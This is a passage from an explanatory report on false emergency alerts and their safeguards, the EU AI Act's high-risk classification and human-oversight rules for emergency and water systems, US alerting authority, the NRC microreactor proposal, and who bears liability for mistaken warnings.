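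The Government of Ontario's investigation found that the live and training systems used the same passwords and templates and could be open at the same time. They differed mainly in colour and in the words "live" and "training". The officer had been in the job for about two months, had missed a week of training because of a flood, and was working a seventh consecutive day.

Practising so often also created many chances for a mistake. With two shift changes a day, staff would switch systems about 730 times a year. If they forgot once in 1,000 times, the province would send a false alert about every 16 months.

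The officer noticed the error at once, but the correction took 108 minutes. Nobody referred to the written procedure for ending an alert sent by mistake. Supervisors disagreed about sending a second alert, and Pelmorex, the company that runs Canada's alert network, advised against it. Reports of a brief, unrelated power loss at Pickering added to the confusion. Officials approved the wording after 80 minutes, and sending it took another 28. Meanwhile, police and fire crews gathered outside the plant and prepared to evacuate everyone within ten kilometres, according to CP24.

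During their training in November 2019, new officers in Ontario brought up Hawaii's false alert, but their instructors gave them no specific advice on preventing or correcting a similar one. After the Hawaii alert, American inspectors had recommended that alert software let users preview and cancel messages, but Ontario's system still had no full preview.

An error in the 2023 ShakeOut, California's annual earthquake drill, was much less serious. The MyShake app was supposed to send a test at 10:19 a.m. on 19 October, which Cal OES's *Earthquake Test Alert for MyShake App Users* (2023) had announced to about 2.8 million users, but some phones sounded at 3:19 a.m. The Los Angeles Times' *Oops! California earthquake early-warning test goes off 7 hours too early* (2023) explains that the test was scheduled for 10:19 Coordinated Universal Time, which is seven hours ahead of California. MyShake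 blamed a "configuration glitch", according to SFist (2023). The audio identified the message as a test, so it woke people without telling them to act.

### Keeping tests away from the public

Most of these errors have a fairly simple safeguard, and a few similar cases suggest others.

| Safeguard | Error it addresses |
|---|---|
| Separate passwords, and a training system with no connection to public networks | Pickering: the officer used the wrong system |
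| A confirmation screen with the full text, area and number of recipients | Hawaii: the same question appeared for tests and live alerts |
| A second person for live alerts | Hawaii: one officer believed the attack was real |
| Drill scripts without the wording of live alerts | Hawaii: the recording said "this is not a drill" |
| Local time on the schedule, and no public tests at night | ShakeOut: the software used the wrong time zone |
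| An area limit that the drill software can't exceed | Stafford County, Virginia: a drill at one school set off alerts at every school |
| Replays and data corrections on an isolated copy | A 1925 earthquake appeared as a new one |

The cause of the Stafford County error was still unknown when Potomac Local's *Stafford schools say a shelter-in-place drill set off an alert* (2026) reported it, so an area limit is only a plausible remedy. In the earthquake case, researchers in 2017 corrected the location of an old Californian earthquake, and the US Geological Survey's software announced it as a new magnitude-6.8 event, according to Route Fifty's *Automation error sends tremors through California* (2017). A newspaper's program then automatically published a story about it (Claims Journal, *Report of Major California Quake a False Alarm*, 2017). Replaying old incidents to test warning software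 could cause the same problem if the test computer can reach a live feed.

Labels help if a test message reaches the public by mistake, but they have to be clear. In February 2026, staff at Michigan State University accidentally sent a training message that read "DRILL, EMERGENCY, ACTIVE VIOLENCE INCIDENT". FOX 47 News' *MSU sends false emergency alert* quotes a student who wondered whether something was wrong. "This is a test. You don't need to do anything" would have been clearer. AP (2018) reported that after Hawaii's false missile alert, the FCC advised agencies not to use "this is not a drill" in exercises.

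Staff who practise only on an isolated system never find out whether the live one works. An authority therefore also needs occasional tests of the whole chain, with harmless text and advance notice to the public, the emergency services and every supervisor on duty. These tests can also go wrong. In 2023, a test meant for television reached phones across Florida at about 4:45 in the morning. FOX6's *Florida's 4 a.m. Emergency Alert test to cell phones* reports that the state blamed its contractor's technical settings, while a county said the state had used the "Live" screen instead of the "Test" screen.

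Some test messages will still reach the public by mistake, so staff should have a correction ready before each test starts. The officer on duty should be allowed to send it immediately, without a supervisor approving the wording. Michigan State's staff corrected their message in two minutes.

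## What the law requires and who is responsible

The law partly determines whether software may send a warning without a person's approval. The European Union has a general law on AI, while American rules mostly cover who may use the alert networks. Neither was written with automatic evacuation orders in mind.

### Three systems under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Many of these appear in Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), this list is exhaustive, and a system's intended purpose determines whether the list covers it. Adding a human reviewer doesn't take a system off the list.

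The table applies the Act and the draft guidelines to three example systems and some variants.

| System | High-risk under Annex III? |
|---|---|
| AI that monitors water pressure for a major supplier | Yes |
| AI that controls chlorine at the same supplier | Arguable, probably yes |
| AI that schedules pumps to save electricity | Probably not |
| AI that ranks emergency calls | Yes, even if a person makes the final decision |
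| AI that only transcribes emergency calls | No |
| AI that writes and sends evacuation orders | Arguable, probably not |
| The same AI, if it also sends out rescue crews | Yes |

These answers could change. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) state, in the part on general principles, that the Commission's guidance isn't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

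Annex III lists AI "safety components" in the supply of water as high-risk. The Commission would treat them as high-risk only if a member state has identified the operator as a critical entity, so the same water plant controller could be high-risk in one town but not in another.

The definition of a safety component makes the chlorine controller a hard case. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, a component still qualifies if either its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or its failure would endanger them. If a supplier marketed the controller as a way to save chemicals, it wouldn't meet the first test, but it would meet the second because an overdose could poison people. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a German law firm's commentary, likewise concludes that the consequences of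 a malfunction can be enough.

The Commission's draft predates the amendment and is narrower. It counts a system as a safety component only if it directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure. Too much chlorine harms customers without damaging a pipe, so a chlorine controller may fall outside that definition. Yet the Commission classes software that predicts sewage overflows affecting drinking water as high-risk, and that danger is also contamination. The Commission also considers whether a backup could prevent the harm, so a controller with an independent device that cuts off an excessive dose has a better claim to be exempt than one without a backup.

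The call-ranking system is easy to classify, because the European Union (2024) included in Annex III any AI intended to "evaluate and classify emergency calls" or to set priorities for sending police, firefighters and medical aid. The European Commission would include software that only flags life-threatening calls in a queue for a human call-taker, but would exclude software that transcribes a bad line and picks out keywords, because this doesn't evaluate the call. That distinction may be hard to maintain in practice, since highlighting "not breathing" in one transcript in effect ranks that call for the call-taker.

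Annex III mentions dispatching responders but not instructing the public, and the Commission's examples for emergency services don't include a system that sends public warnings. The Commission excludes general disaster forecasting from this category because forecasting has no link to dispatch. By the same reasoning, software that only writes and sends an evacuation order would also be excluded.

Evacuation software might still count as high-risk. The Commission suggests that emergency first response services may include organisations that carry out evacuations. It would also assess linked AI modules as one system, so an evacuation module that feeds a dispatch module could make the whole system high-risk. Software that changes traffic lights along the escape route might count as a safety component in road traffic. A court might also consider it absurd to regulate software that sends one ambulance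 but not software that sends 50,000 people onto the roads. However, the list in Annex III is exhaustive, which leaves little room for that argument. The Commission can propose additions to Annex III through a delegated act, which would be clearer than stretching the existing wording.

Even when a system is not classed as high-risk, Article 50 of the Act requires organisations to label AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. An alerting authority that let AI write and send evacuation messages might therefore have to use part of a short message to say that AI wrote it.

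### What Article 14 asks of human overseers

Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
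- stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Assigning it to a night officer who needs a superior's permission to press the stop button would probably not meet this requirement.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each output. Oversight must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting, so letting a person veto outputs could be enough to comply. The Act requires two people to verify a result only for certain systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data.

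Being aware of automation bias is also a weak safeguard. Even experienced radiologists often followed wrong suggestions in the mammography experiment described earlier. A supplier could meet the wording of Article 14 with a training slide about bias, but showing the officer the camera image before the software's answer would probably help more.

The safe state is easier to define for some systems than for others. If staff stop the call-ranking system, they can answer calls in the order they arrive. The chlorine controller can fall back to a fixed dose. But an evacuation system that stops during a wildfire leaves residents without warnings, so stopping it is safe only if staff can immediately send messages another way.

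None of these requirements for high-risk systems applies yet. The European Union postponed them from August 2026, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| Systems | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products under EU safety laws | 2 August 2028 |
| Existing systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

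Other systems on the market before the relevant start date fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly. A call-ranking system that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore run unchanged in a public control room until August 2030 without complying with Article 14. A private water company could keep using an unchanged controller indefinitely without complying.

### Who may send alerts in the United States

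The President and thousands of federal, state, tribal, territorial and local bodies may send official alerts, according to the FCC. To use FEMA's gateway, a local authority must sign an agreement with FEMA, complete training and get its state's approval for the kinds of alert it will send. State law determines who may order an evacuation, often a governor, mayor or sheriff. A county office may therefore be technically able to send an evacuation order that only the sheriff can lawfully give.

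An AI company can't send official alerts on its own authority, though it can notify users of its own app, as Citizen does. The FCC's 2026 order does not cover whether a person must approve an alert.

Federal agencies have further rules for their own AI. In memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) defined AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. OMB presumes that AI performing safety-critical functions in emergency services is high-impact, although an agency can decide that a particular use is not.

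An agency that uses high-impact AI must test it before deployment, assess its likely effects, monitor it and train its operators. The agency must also provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe. People affected must have a way to appeal where appropriate, although an appeal is little use against an evacuation order that lasts six hours. OMB gave agencies a year to comply and told them to stop using high-impact AI that didn't meet these requirements, unless the agency's chief AI officer granted a waiver.

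OMB's rules would apply if the National Weather Service used AI to decide on flood warnings. They don't bind a county that buys an AI evacuation tool, even if the tool's messages pass through FEMA's gateway. States and counties make most evacuation decisions, so the rules don't cover most evacuation orders. A county could still require the same tests and monitoring in its contract with the supplier.

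### The proposal for microreactors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has proposed rules that would rely less on operators being present. Its existing rules for power reactors require a licensed operator at the controls whenever the reactor is running. The proposed Part 57, which the NRC describes as a performance-based framework, would apply to microreactors and other reactors with similarly low risks. It would allow remote and autonomous operation, and one licensed operator might oversee a whole fleet, according to Power Magazine.

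The safety argument depends largely on limiting the possible harm. According to Power Magazine, the NRC could concentrate on the worst hypothetical accident instead of analysing many scenarios. If even that accident would do little harm outside the site, the absence of an operator matters less. This reasoning doesn't apply well to public warnings, because the worst result of a false evacuation order may be thousands of people driving into a fire.

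Supervising a fleet also raises the problem of shared faults. Grosvenor and colleagues cite operating experience in which the main concern with digital control systems was software errors common to every identical copy. Suppose one operator oversees ten identical reactors, and checking an unexpected shutdown takes five minutes. If a software error shuts down all ten at once, the operator won't reach the last one for 45 minutes. Ten shutdowns at different times would be much easier to handle.

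The NRC published its proposed Part 57 on 1 May 2026, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), and held a public meeting on 20 May (NRC, *Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking*, 2026). Comments closed on 15 June. Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* notes that the agency asked specific questions about remote and autonomous operation. Part 57 was still a proposal in September 2026, so its provisions on autonomy may change.

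### Who answers for a false or late instruction

Suppose an AI system tells the wrong half of a town to evacuate, and someone dies on the road. Four parties might have contributed to the mistake. In the United States, each has some legal protection, though the details vary by state.

| Party | Possible mistake | Common protection |
|---|---|---|
| Official | Approved the wrong area or waited too long | Immunity for decisions that involve judgement, often lost for gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing |
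| Agency | Left the desk unstaffed or skipped tests | Immunity under emergency laws, and limits on suing over a duty owed to the public as a whole |
| Software supplier | Lost the boundary of the target area | Limits in its contract, and doubt about whether software is legally a "product" |
| Mobile network | Delivered the alert late or not at all | Federal immunity if it meets its obligations under the alerting law |

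Legislators have good reason to grant officials immunity, because an official who could lose their house over a false alert might wait for certainty, and people could drown in the meantime. But immunity may leave victims with nobody to sue, even if everyone agrees that the instruction was wrong. A public compensation fund would help them without making officials more hesitant.

Immunity also gives agencies an incentive to write vague plans. Under federal law, the usual immunity protects choices that involve judgement, but not a failure to follow a specific mandatory rule. An agency with a rule such as "evacuate when the gauge reaches 4 metres" may therefore be easier to sue than one whose plan tells staff to "consider all relevant factors". The precise rule is better for residents and much easier to automate. Legislators could remove this incentive by protecting agencies that publish, test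 and follow precise rules.

Immunity is less clear when software makes the decision. Choosing to adopt the software probably counts as a judgement by the agency, but failing to install a required update probably doesn't. The supplier may argue that it only provided a tool, especially if the county set the threshold.

European law gives injured people a stronger claim against suppliers. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A victim has to prove a defect, damage and a link between them, but not that the supplier was careless. Courts can order disclosure of evidence and, in technically complex cases, may presume a defect. National law still governs claims against the alerting authority, and each EU country decides how far it will fine public bodies for breaking the AI Act.

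Officials can also face criminal proceedings, as in the Valencia investigation. In 2012, an Italian court convicted six scientists and a civil protection official of manslaughter for falsely reassuring residents of L'Aquila before the 2009 earthquake. Appeal judges acquitted the scientists in 2014 but upheld the official's conviction with a reduced sentence. Authorities that use AI to write all-clear messages should keep this case in mind, because a false reassurance can kill people just as a missed warning can.

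### Blaming the last person in the chain

The easiest person to blame is often the one who pressed the button or failed to press it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because the operator takes the blame for a system they had little control over. One of her examples is Three Mile Island, where investigators at first focused on the operators' mistakes.

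Hawaii dismissed the officer who sent the false missile alert, and the head of his agency resigned. The officer had made a serious mistake, but dismissing him did not fix the misleading drill recording or the software's uninformative confirmation prompt.

In 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. The software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. The safety driver, who had been watching a video on her phone, later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors didn't charge Uber, but federal investigators criticised the company for supervising its drivers poorly and noted that it had cut the crew from two people to one. The driver was clearly at fault, but Uber had given one person a monotonous job that people are known to do badly.

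Before blaming a duty officer for a mistaken warning, an investigator should establish whether the officer had enough time to check it, information that could have revealed the error, and the authority to stop it. An officer who has ten seconds to veto a warning but needs 30 seconds to check it can only guess. More time would not help an officer who sees only the output of a faulty sensor. In both cases, the people who designed or approved the arrangement are more responsible than the officer.

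Answering these questions requires a record of what the officer saw, when it appeared and which controls were available. The AI Act requires organisations to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, but the investigation in Valencia has lasted far longer. An authority should keep the full record of any serious incident until all inquiries and court cases are over.

### Mandatory approval or measured performance

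A law could require a person to approve every evacuation order. This requirement is simple and easy to inspect. Residents would know that an accountable official had decided to disrupt their lives, which matters when the order puts some people at risk to protect others. An official may also recognise a situation that the AI system's tests did not cover. Because disasters are rare, the system may take decades to build a convincing track record.

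Requiring human approval by law doesn't make the approval useful. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policies and argued that people often can't perform the oversight assigned to them, and that the policies can make faulty software look acceptable. He wanted agencies to show, before adopting a system, that it is appropriate and that any proposed human oversight works. For an earthquake warning, mandatory approval would make the warning too late.

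A law could instead set limits on errors and delays. It might require an authority to send a flood warning within ten minutes of a defined trigger, test the whole warning process every year, and publish its false, missed and late alerts. These duties would apply equally whether software, people or both issued the warnings. The tests and published records would also reveal officials who approve every alert or can't be reached.

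Choosing and measuring the right results is difficult. Legal standards based only on false alerts will lead authorities to raise their thresholds and miss more hazards. Speed targets may reward fast messages that nobody understands. The FCC's stated goals for the alerting systems describe what the systems can do, such as notify the public rapidly. USGS told the FCC that these goals focus on capabilities instead of public safety outcomes, but the FCC kept them, reasoning that they already covered such concerns. Outcomes matter more, but a county may go decades without a major flood, so regulators would need to combine data from many counties and use realistic tests.

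Human approval is the better default for slow hazards and for new AI systems with little evidence behind them, provided the law also sets a deadline and a fallback if nobody answers. An authority could apply to issue warnings automatically for a particular hazard after running the software alongside its officers and publishing the results. A named official should sign the decision to automate warnings, because that official, rather than whoever is on duty, will have authorised the warnings that follow.
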